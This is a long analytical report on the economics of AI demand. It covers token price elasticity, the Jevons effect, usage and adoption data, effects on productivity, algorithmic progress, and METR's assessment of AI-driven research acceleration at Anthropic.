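Efficiency gains might end a shortage or make it worse, depending on how customers respond to lower prices. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is above 1, customers spend more in total after a price cut. A 10% cut, for example, raises total spending if use grows by more than about 11%.

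This is often called the Jevons effect. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*).

Suppose customers spend $100 million a year on tokens. The table shows what happens at two elasticities if the price falls by 10% or 90%.

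| Price elasticity | Use after a 10% cut | Spending after a 10% cut | Use after a 90% cut | Spending after a 90% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 5% | $95 million | 3.2 times as high | $32 million |
| 1.5 | up 17% | $105 million | 32 times as high | $316 million |

If the price fell by 90% because each chip could do ten times as much work, the number of chips needed would change in the same proportion as spending. At an elasticity of 0.5, two thirds of the chips would be free for other uses, such as training. At 1.5, the developer would need three times as many chips, so better serving methods would worsen the shortage while raising revenue.

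Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated the price elasticity of demand from daily sales on OpenRouter. A simple comparison across models gave 0.55. This probably understates customers' sensitivity to price, because better models tend to cost more and also attract more use. To avoid this problem, they compared companies that sell the same open model at different prices and got 1.08. When they also allowed for lasting differences between sellers and daily changes in each model's popularity, they got 1.11, with a margin of error from about 0.7 to 1.5.

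The estimate of 1.11 applies to one seller of one model, so it doesn't show a Jevons effect across the whole market. A seller that cuts its price by 10% gains about 12% more use, but much of that comes from other companies selling the identical product. If all the sellers cut their prices together, each would gain less. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper sellers automatically, so part of the gain doesn't come from customers' decisions. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the elasticity for the whole market is well below 1 in the short run.

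Other estimates based on OpenRouter data are similar. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, by whoisnnamdi, found an elasticity of almost exactly 1. Lisk (2026), a student paper, estimated an average of 0.78 when one product changes its price. At 0.78, a seller that raised its price by 10% would lose only 7% of its use, so it would earn about 2% more revenue and spend less on serving. A company that wanted the most profit this year would therefore raise its price. Either the estimate is too low, or developers are keeping prices down to win customers and letting investors cover the difference. If developers are doing this, customers are using more than they would buy at prices that cover a developer's full costs.

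Energy researchers have had to assume an elasticity because their forecasts extend to mid-century. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) used 0.7 as its main value and tested 0.2 and 1.2. It based this range on studies of internet services and Bitcoin, not on AI sales. The main value looks low beside 1.11, but it is a reasonable guess for a whole market, where customers have fewer alternatives.

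Kim and colleagues found that the choice of elasticity hardly mattered, since electricity use changed by no more than 5% across the range. But they held the efficiency of computing fixed, so little in the test would have made computing cheaper. If the price of computing fell tenfold, use would rise 1.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.2 and 16-fold at 1.2. In an industry where prices fall that quickly, the elasticity is one of the most important numbers in the forecast.

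Nobody has a good estimate of the long-run elasticity, which could be much higher. A firm that needs nine months to approve a new tool won't react to this week's discount, but it may start a project next year that would have cost too much at the old price. Total spending on AI has grown while the price of a given capability has fallen sharply, which Axios calls a classic case of the Jevons effect. But better models and wider adoption could also explain the growth. If the market's elasticity is below 1, industry revenue can grow only through those two, because price cuts alone would shrink it.

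### Cheap old abilities and expensive new ones

The price of a fixed level of AI capability has fallen very quickly. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. Epoch AI estimates that prices have fallen by 9x to 900x a year, depending on the level of performance. Yet the average price OpenRouter's customers paid was fairly stable in 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens and $2–4 per million output tokens. On average, customers bought better models instead of paying less for the old ones.

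Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, separate these changes in a draft on how to measure AI in national statistics. Leaving aside general inflation,

fall in price for a given quality = rise in capability + fall in posted price

where each term is a rate of change. If a new version is twice as capable and costs the same per token, the price of capability has halved even though the posted price hasn't moved. Closed models, which only their developers and licensed partners can sell, have mostly improved in this way. Their developers rarely change a model's price after launch, and Anthropic introduced Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anyone with enough chips can sell an open model, and competition pushes those prices down.

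Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models processed about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, at an average of six times the price of open models. That would give closed models about 96% of the spending. Differences in test scores don't fully explain the premium, because Demirer and colleagues found that open models were still 87% cheaper than closed models with equal scores. Buyers may be paying for abilities that the tests miss, or for privacy, support and a familiar name.

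Part of the premium also covers higher serving costs. In Sevilla's example from May, GPT-5.5 was priced at $30 per million output tokens and Kimi K2.6 at $4. GPT-5.5 scored eight points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the price rose about 29% for each extra point. Sevilla guessed that OpenAI kept half of its price as gross margin, while Kimi's developer sold at close to cost. GPT-5.5 would then cost $15 to serve, nearly four times as much as Kimi, and only the remaining doubling of the price would come from having the better model.

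Many customers don't pay the premium for the best models. In December 2025, about 90% of OpenRouter's tokens went to models that scored 0.6 or less on a combined test index, while the best model scored above 0.7. Programmers used models with an average score of 0.51, and the models used for translation averaged 0.32. Translation customers paid 17 cents per million input tokens, while those working on search-engine optimisation paid $1.40. A better model would probably win more spending from programmers. The low scores and prices in translation are consistent with how slowly customers there switch models, and most of them would notice only a lower price.

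Dylan Patel's figures allow a rough comparison between the value of chips and that of a better model. Computing power costs about $10–15 million a year per megawatt, and he said almost anyone can earn slightly more than that by renting chips and selling an open model such as Kimi. Anthropic's revenue has been as high as $50 million per megawatt of serving capacity. The chips are much the same in both cases, so most of the difference of $35 million or more must come from Anthropic's models and its customers' attachment to them. If only chips were scarce, companies with ordinary models would earn that much too.

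The $50 million per megawatt can't apply to all of Anthropic's chips. At that rate, 1.6 gigawatts would produce its October run rate of $81 billion, and Dylan Patel expected the company to have more than 5 gigawatts by the end of the year. Either Anthropic uses most of its capacity for something other than serving customers, or the figure describes an unusually good period.

Such a wide gap gives the leading developers a reason to outbid everyone else for chips. Dylan Patel thinks they would have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt to get 70% of the world's computing power in 2028, which would transfer much of the reward for better models to data centre owners. He also thinks their revenue per megawatt could stall or decline if they held back their best models, because competitors would catch up with the models they sell. The leading developers would then be less able to pay for scarce chips,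 so delaying the release of better models would leave them short of computing power.

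## Usage records and surveys: who uses AI, for what, and what stops the rest

Usage records reflect demand more directly than chip rents do because they show what customers do with finished models. In the most detailed records, a small group of firms accounts for most of the spending.

### A few firms, mostly writing code

The payments company Ramp tracks what American businesses spend on AI through its cards and bill-payment service. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reported that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic. In October the typical firm in the top 1% spent $10,200 per employee, while the median firm spent $16.32 per employee, less than the price of a $20 chatbot subscription. Most of the big spenders are venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies, so a bad year for start-up funding could reduce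 AI developers' revenue even if their models kept improving.

Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department, though they were spending less than in the summer. Customer support's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3%. This is the clearest sign so far of a second large use, but Kharazian expects support teams to choose fast, cheap models over the best ones.

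Coding makes up a smaller share of conversations than of spending. Anthropic's March Economic Index (2026) sampled a million conversations and classed 35% of those on Claude's website as computing or mathematical tasks. Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that coding help accounts for 4.6% of ChatGPT requests and practical advice for 28.1%. Some programmers have moved from chat windows to coding tools. Conversations also vary widely in size. In the June edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) found that building an app takes more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation. A typical explanation takes about a fifth as many as the median, so one app uses as much computing power as fifteen or more explanations.

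### Broad use and deep use

By February 2026, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of occupations. This figure measures only breadth, because a task counts even if Claude seldom does it. It had barely changed since November. New users were bringing less valuable work. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations on Claude's website, and the average wage for the kind of work people brought there fell from $49.30 an hour to $47.90.

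OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes users returning more often over time and with a wider range of tasks. OpenAI kept improving its models over the same period, so users could be responding to more capable models or becoming more familiar with the product.

Anthropic's March data come closer to separating the two, because they compare people who used Claude in the same week. Those who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The gap was about 3 points when comparing people doing the same narrow tasks, and 4 points after Anthropic also controlled for model, country and type of use. Claude judged which conversations had succeeded, and people who got poor results may have left before they could count as experienced. If the gap is real, some failures that seem to be caused by a weak model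 happen because users haven't learned to work with it.

People also leave more decisions to the model in Claude Code than in chat, even when both run on Claude Sonnet. The median chat that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. A developer can therefore get more work out of an existing model by selling it in a different form, which costs much less than training a new one.

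Gaps in use between places are closing slowly, if at all. The 20 countries with the highest Claude use per person raised their share of per-person use from 45% to 48% between November and February. American states were still converging, but Anthropic now expects them to reach roughly equal use in five to nine years, up from its earlier estimate of two to five. Income doesn't fully explain such gaps. OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* reports that, among the 70 or so countries with the most ChatGPT use, some had three times as much reasoning use per person as others, and the leaders were not all wealthy.

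Even heavy business use depends on people being at work. If agents ran around the clock, Sunday would account for about 14% of the week's tokens. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that Sunday's share of tokens among Ramp's customers fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as its share of card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use. Large numbers of unsupervised agents would have raised Sunday's share. The fall doesn't prove that agents became less independent, though, because later adopters may work fewer weekends than the founders and programmers who came first.

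### Who moves to a better model

OpenRouter's customers move to newer models within weeks, but companies with contracts and approved tools might be expected to take longer.

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) tracked the company's business customers through the releases of GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 in September. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), weekly requests to the frontier reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active user, while requests of all kinds rose 1.4-fold. The frontier models' share of requests therefore grew about 2.5-fold in seven months. This is good evidence that firms will use stronger models when they have them, but requests under a subscription don't show how much more firms would pay for them.

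OpenAI's researchers also asked whether better models caused the change. They compared 19 kinds of department and found that frontier use grew faster where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval, the test of professional tasks. The correlation was 0.34, so differences in improvement account for about an eighth of the differences in growth. With only 19 departments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, so the true correlation could be zero. The researchers wrote that benchmarks don't capture everything that influences use.

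Customers who pay by the token are more selective. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that frontier models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in September, partly because some companies had made cheaper models the default for all staff. Those companies said that standard models still performed very well. Frontier models still accounted for 67.7% of spending in September and 69.5% in October. At the September shares, a frontier token must have cost, on average, about two and a half times as much as a standard one.

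People seem to use stronger models for more valuable work. In Anthropic's March data, each extra $10 in the hourly wage for a task raised the share of conversations using Opus, then its strongest class of model, by 1.5 percentage points on the website and 2.8 points on the API. By June, Opus served 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of other conversations. Programmers apparently notice the difference in quality, while many other users don't notice it or don't need to. But Sonnet was the default on the website, and Opus used up a subscriber's allowance faster, so some people may have stayed with Sonnet for reasons that had little to do with quality.

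The average price per million tokens in Ramp's data also fell by 21% in the month to early November, while October token spending rose by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. If prices fell by a similar amount at both companies, customers used 27–29% more tokens for nearly the same money. That looks like a price elasticity of about 1, but the true elasticity is probably smaller, because use was already growing and part of the price fall came from customers choosing cheaper models. Anthropic's total revenue run rate was growing by about 8% a month that autumn, so Ramp's data probably omit much of the growth, perhaps because the largest buyers pay through cloud companies.

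Businesses often add a second AI vendor without dropping the first. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) reported that the share of Ramp's businesses paying Anthropic quadrupled in the year to April 2026, while OpenAI's share hardly changed. Kharazian, in *Anthropic's breakout month*, found that 16% of businesses paid both, up from 8% a year earlier. The October figures imply much more overlap. Anthropic had 44.8% of businesses as customers and OpenAI 40.6%, a total of 85.4%, but only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both companies, or about half of the firms that paid for AI. A firm that pays both can move work to a better model from either company the day it appears, without a new contract or security review.

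### How many firms use AI depends on the question

Published adoption rates range from about 10% to nearly 90% of firms. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) argues that there is no single rate, because surveys of use, payment records and measures of financial return track different things.

In the consulting firm McKinsey's survey, 36% of respondents work at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses of every size, most of them small. Until late 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in producing goods or services in the previous two weeks, so a law firm that used a chatbot only for marketing could reasonably answer no. The Bureau then changed the question to cover any business function, and the reported rate rose from roughly 10% to roughly 17% within months.

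Other surveys put the question to executives or workers. Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) asked a nationally representative sample of Americans about their own use of generative AI for *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*.

| Survey or record | Who is covered | What counts as use | Share |
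|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | The firm actively uses AI | About 70% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | More than 85,000 US businesses | A payment for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
| Bick and colleagues, late 2024 | Employed Americans aged 18–64 | Generative AI for work in the previous week | 23% |
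| Census Bureau, late 2025, new wording | US businesses | Any business function in the previous two weeks | About 17% |
| Census Bureau, autumn 2025, old wording | US businesses | Producing goods or services in the previous two weeks | About 10% |

The dates differ, so some of the spread is growth, but most of it probably comes from the samples and definitions. Counting firms also gives a lower percentage than counting their workers. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* cites an older study in which fewer than 6% of firms used AI, but those firms employed 18% of workers.

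Tracking one series over time is more useful than comparing surveys. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reported that adoption had stalled at 45% in November 2025. Kharazian thought a jump in model capability had caused the rise earlier that year, but that its effect had faded and another rise might need another technological gain. Coding agents improved sharply that winter, and by October 2026 adoption had reached 56.8%. His explanation fits You and Bye's idea that each new level of capability starts its own adoption curve. However, Ramp's customers may also have changed between the two dates.

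Adoption rates don't measure how much each firm uses AI. A business that pays for one subscription counts the same as one that spends $10,000 a month on every employee, and only the second matters much to a developer's revenue. Adoption could therefore reach 100% before most of the possible spending has happened.

### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

The most widely repeated statistic about business AI comes from *The GenAI Divide*, which Project NANDA at MIT published in the summer of 2025. It stated that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, despite $30–40 billion of investment. News reports usually said instead that 95% of pilot projects had failed.

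The project's own figures don't support that version. Its researchers estimated that 60% of organisations had investigated an AI tool built for a particular task, 20% had reached a pilot, and 5% had put one into successful use. By those estimates, 25% of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, and most of the 95% never ran one. The researchers reported that 80% of organisations had looked into general chatbots such as ChatGPT and 40% had deployed them.

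The evidence was also thin: interviews at 52 organisations, 153 survey responses from senior leaders, and a review of about 300 publicly announced projects. A tool counted as a success only if users or executives reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so a modest saving that nobody measured would count as no return. The group also works on infrastructure for AI agents, and its proposed remedy included agents that remember and adapt.

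A success rate of 25% would still disappoint a firm's finance department, though it isn't unusual for a new technology. Executives attributed the failures to tools that didn't remember feedback or adapt to the way they worked. Dwarkesh Patel has the same complaint about his video editing. A better model could fix this, so *The GenAI Divide* is partly evidence that research is the limit, although people usually cite it as evidence of slow deployment.

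### Why people don't hand over more work

The Census Bureau has also asked firms that don't plan to use AI why not. The most common answer by far was that AI doesn't apply to the business. This answer is hard to classify because a roofing company might give it if it has nothing for a language model to do, if its owner doesn't know that a model can write estimates, or if the owner tried one and found the estimates wrong.

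People who already use AI give more specific reasons. In June, Anthropic published a survey of about 9,700 regular Claude users that asked which tasks AI would never be able to do. The most common explanations were that AI lacks judgement, awareness of context and the ability to reason about particular situations. Some respondents, especially those with at least 15 years of experience, mentioned building trust and managing people. The experienced group's estimates of the share of their work that AI could do were also about 10 percentage points lower than those of people in their first year. The sample is far from typical, since about 30% of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women.

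Cost is another obstacle, and the best numbers on it come from computer vision, an older kind of AI. The research that Brookings describes looked at 414 work tasks that computer vision could take over. Checking ingredients is about 6% of a baker's job, so a bakery with five bakers earning $48,000 each would save at most about $14,000 a year by automating it. Adapting a vision system to that bakery would cost much more. Across the economy, automation would save firms money on tasks that account for only 23% of the pay for vision tasks. If one supplier could sell the same system to a whole industry, that share would rise to as much as 88%, even if the system did not improve.

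Language models need less adaptation than those vision systems did, because anyone can give them instructions in plain words. They still need access to records, tests and somebody to check the results. Checking has become the main limit even at Anthropic, which has few other obstacles. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August, AI agents that staff worked with directly were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would take non-technical employees half the working week. Staff built tools to monitor the agents, so some of the time AI saved went into managing it.

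The table sorts these obstacles by the limit they most likely point to.

| Stated obstacle | Who reports it | Most likely limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI doesn't apply to the business | Firms with no plans to use AI (Census Bureau) | Lack of need, though ignorance or weak models may be behind it |
| A cheaper model is good enough | Companies that set cheaper defaults (Ramp) | Lack of need for more capability |
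| AI lacks judgement and context | Regular Claude users (Anthropic) | Lack of ability, or deployment where someone could write the context down |
| The work depends on trust between people | Experienced Claude users (Anthropic) | Lack of ability, or customers who want a person |
| Tools don't remember feedback | Executives (Project NANDA) | Lack of ability |
| Setting up costs more than the work is worth | Researchers studying vision systems (Brookings) | Difficulty of deployment |
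| Nobody has time to check the output | Staff at a heavy user (Wilmers and colleagues) | Difficulty of deployment, which more reliable models would ease |

Light users tend to say they have no need for AI, while heavy users tend to say that it can't do enough or that they can't keep up with it. If most revenue comes from 1% of firms, the heavy users' answers are the better guide to next year's revenue. More reliable models would reduce nearly all of the heavy users' complaints. The light users' answers are more relevant to how large the market could eventually become.

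### Effects on jobs, pay and output

If AI were bringing people large benefits, some of those benefits should appear in pay or profits. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbots had no significant effect on either, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 1%. Workers reported saving about 3% of their time, and only 3–7% of their productivity gains turned into higher pay. Together, those figures imply a raise of about 0.1–0.2%, which is too small to detect even with these records.

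The study covers 2023 and 2024, before coding agents were very useful, and Danish pay adjusts slowly. It also measures what workers gained. Employers could have kept the other 93% or more of the benefit, or workers could have spent the saved time on longer breaks. The results don't show which happened, but an AI developer could charge for the benefit only if employers kept it.

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives at more than 80% of firms also reported that AI had affected neither employment nor productivity over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. The executives used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week, so many were judging it with little first-hand experience.

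Kharazian (2026), in *Does AI eliminate jobs?*, linked Ramp's payments to employment records for more than 21,000 American firms and reported that those adopting AI increased their employment by 10%, including entry-level hiring. Growth may have caused some of the adoption, because a growing firm has more money for software and needs more staff. Wilmers and colleagues partly avoided this problem by following the same Anthropic employees over time, and found that the employees' output rose as they took up new AI tools. The company also produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. But Anthropic was growing extremely fast, which makes sales easier to close with or without AI, and it has an interest in the result.

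Effects of this size are hard to see in national statistics. If a quarter of workers saved 3% of their time and used all of it productively, output per hour would rise by 0.75% in total. Spread over three years, that is a quarter of a percentage point a year, well within the ordinary variation of the figures. Bontadini and colleagues find that making and using software accounted for about half of American labour productivity growth, and half of its acceleration since 2017, but that acceleration started years before ChatGPT, so most of it can't be due to language models. Much of the visible gain is also among the makers of the technology. The same study finds that the industries that produce software, only about 6% of the economy outside farming, contributed more than 40% of the acceleration in productivity not explained by added labour or capital.

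Data centre construction is much easier to see. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, report that American investment in computers and related equipment grew at annual rates of 104%, 62% and 46% in the first three quarters of 2025. Much of the hardware was imported, so it added less to GDP than those figures suggest. They consider the effects of adoption on productivity too recent to assess reliably. Strong GDP growth in 2025 is therefore evidence that investors expected demand, not that customers were benefiting.

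### How much ability is going unused?

Amodei has estimated that models can already do about ten times as much as enterprises manage to deploy. If he is right, most of the value of today's models is unrealized because nobody has set them up to provide it. He hasn't published a calculation, and the number depends a lot on what one compares.

OpenAI calls the gap a capability overhang and measures it among its own customers. *Ending the Capability Overhang* reports that a power user on the Plus plan (one at the 95th percentile) uses seven times as much reasoning computation as the median user. Power users use almost three times as much per message, so they must also send about two and a half times as many messages. Everyone on the plan pays the same price for the same models, so the difference can't come from what the models can do.

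The median user isn't necessarily missing out. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that OpenAI equates more reasoning with more productivity, and that OpenAI would benefit most from increased use. Some people also have harder problems than others. A retired teacher who plans holidays with ChatGPT may already be getting everything she wants from it, and would gain nothing by using as much reasoning as an engineer.

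Comparing tasks works better than comparing tokens. Anthropic has three measures of the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do. The first is an outside judgement of what a language model could do in theory. The second is the share that workers think AI could do on its own. The third, and lowest, is the share that Anthropic sees people doing with Claude. The gap between the second and third comes closest to measuring unused ability, because it relies on people who know the work. It still overstates unused ability, since respondents use AI more than most people in their occupations and may use rival products for tasks they don't bring to Claude. It could also be wrong because workers misjudge what models can do, as METR's programmers did.

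The gap should also exclude tasks that aren't worth setting up. Suppose a model could do 100 of a company's tasks and the company uses it for ten, which would match Amodei's estimate. If only 23% of the tasks were worth the cost of adapting the model, as in the vision study, the company could profitably use it for 23, and the real gap would be 2.3-fold. Language models are cheaper to adapt, so the real gap is probably between 2.3-fold and tenfold. Better models could widen or narrow it. If ability doubled in a year while deployment grew by 80%, a tenfold gap would widen to elevenfold, even though few industries have ever expanded that fast.

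AI developers' own staff show how far use can go when there are few obstacles. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that nearly everyone at OpenAI used Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work. Use was lower and more uneven at other organisations, even though the number of active users grew fivefold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's level of use is an upper limit, because its staff don't pay for Codex, can ask its makers for help, and do the kind of work it does best. An insurance company with the same tool would probably use it much less.

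An experiment could settle more than these comparisons. A developer could take several hundred business customers of similar size and give a random third of them free engineers to connect the existing model to their systems. Another third would get a better model but no help, and the rest would get neither. OpenAI already lends engineers to some customers, so the main extra step would be choosing those customers at random. If use grew several-fold over the next year at the firms with engineers but hardly grew at those with the better model, Amodei's estimate would look about right, and the developer would probably earn more by hiring engineers than by paying for a larger training run.

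## Studies of research inside the laboratories: what limits model improvement

If a developer pays for better models rather than for engineers to set up existing ones, the best purchase depends on which step of the research is delaying the others.

### From an idea to a release

A research cycle begins when a researcher proposes a change, such as a new way of filtering training data. Researchers train two small models, one with the change and one without, and compare them. Many changes don't help. Researchers test the promising ones on larger models, because a gain in a small model can disappear in a big one. The developer combines the changes that still help in a final training run, tests the finished model's abilities and safety, and releases it. Developers don't publish what each step costs, so the table is only a rough guide.

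| Step | Researchers' time | Computing power | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a change | Most of the cost | Very little | Hard to predict |
| Test it at small scale | Writing and checking code | Little per test, but there are many tests | Short |
| Scale it up | Finding out why results differ from the small tests | Probably the largest total | Longer, because each test depends on the last |
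| Final training run | A team that watches for faults | Very large for a single run | Weeks or months |
| Evaluate | Designing tests and judging the answers | Modest | Hard to shorten safely |
| Release | Mostly engineers and sales staff | Serving capacity | Depends on free chips and safety reviews |

Testing changes at increasing scale can take far more computing power than the final training run. Suppose a developer tests 2,000 changes using 0.1% of the final run's computing power each, 200 using 1% each and 50 using 10% each. Together, those tests use as much computing power as nine final runs, so the final run accounts for a tenth of the total.

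These proportions match Epoch AI's estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the 90% covers all training that didn't directly affect the weights of a public product, so it includes abandoned models. They cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

If OpenAI divided its chips well between experiments and final training runs, the last dollar spent on each brought the same improvement. With 90% of computing power going to experiments and 10% to final runs, increasing the computing power for experiments by 1% costs nine times as much as doing the same for final runs, so it should also produce about nine times the gain. That ratio is rough, because experiments also help later models, and a larger final run often produces a model that costs more to serve. But it suggests that a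 developer with extra money would put most of it into experiments.

### How fast algorithms improve

Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown almost as fast as the world's AI computing capacity. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, while computing capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year. The staff figures include salespeople and lawyers, so the number of researchers may have grown more slowly.

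Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, but their estimate covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of text. Ho's later estimate of 10x a year covers all stages. Another estimate for all stages is only 3.5x, so the difference in coverage doesn't explain the whole gap between 3x and 10x. Over three years, a gain of 3x a year cuts the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 27, while 10x a year cuts it by a factor of 1,000.

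Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure algorithmic efficiency. They can't observe it directly, so they usually measure how much models have improved, estimate how much of that extra computing power would explain, and attribute the rest to algorithms. If a model improves as much as a 15-fold increase in computing power would predict, the gain attributed to algorithms is 3x if its developer used five times as much computing power, but 10x if it used only 1.5 times as much. Developers have disclosed little about training computation since 2024, so researchers have to estimate it, and the resulting error could be large.

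The rate of improvement also depends on model size. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that pretraining methods improved by 1.5x a year for small models and 2.5x for the largest ones. The computing power needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold over seven years, or about 2.5x a year.

Some of the measured progress also comes from better data, which developers can buy. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really data progress. They think filtering pretraining text gives a one-time boost, while developers can more easily keep buying or generating practice tasks for the later stages of training.

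### Whether researchers can replace experiments

A laboratory with more researchers than chips could have them think harder about which experiments to run. A laboratory with more chips than researchers could try many ideas and keep whatever works. How well either approach works depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which Jones and Tonetti used for tasks in the whole economy. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally,

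research effort = (½ × labour^k + ½ × experiments^k)^(1/k), where k = 1 − 1/σ

Labour and experiments both equal 1 at today's level. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of their product. The table shows how research effort changes when one input grows and the other stays fixed. The results are the same whichever input grows.

| Increase in one input | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
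| 2 times | 1.3 times the effort | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |

The elasticity of substitution between research labour and chips (σ) matters a great deal if AI suddenly gives a laboratory the equivalent of a hundred times as many researchers, but hardly at all for a developer deciding whether to double its experimental chips next year. At σ = 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double research effort, so money for chips would be essential.

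In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power. If researchers become twice as expensive relative to chips, a cost-conscious laboratory should double its chips per researcher if σ is 1, but increase them by only 41% if σ is 0.5.

Whitfill and Wu found that labour and computing power were substitutes if useful experiments can stay the same size, but complements if each experiment has to use a fixed fraction of the computing power of the largest training run. Computing power for the largest runs has grown 4–5x a year, faster than the total stock of chips. A laboratory whose chips grow 3.3-fold in a year can run 3.3 times as many experiments if their size stays the same, but 18–34% fewer if they grow with the largest run. Cunningham and colleagues, including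 Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

More of the same data probably wouldn't settle the question. Laboratories bought chips partly because chips got cheaper, but also because they came to believe that larger models would work better and investors gave them more money to act on that belief. These changes happened at a few companies over the same few years, so it is hard to isolate the response to prices.

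### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders got their best look at a laboratory's research when METR studied Anthropic in 2026. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff there from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work.

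METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. The public evidence is mostly Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

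The speed-up is smaller in some versions of the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that unreleased internal models rule this out.

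METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI raises that pace by two thirds. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause, but thought other factors had played a larger role in late 2025.

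An ordinary research discovery can also speed up AI progress. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models. To attribute an acceleration to AI, METR therefore had to rule out a similar discovery, and readers can't check how it did so.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and the report discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Its stated purpose was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to tell whether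 chips or people limit Anthropic's research. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

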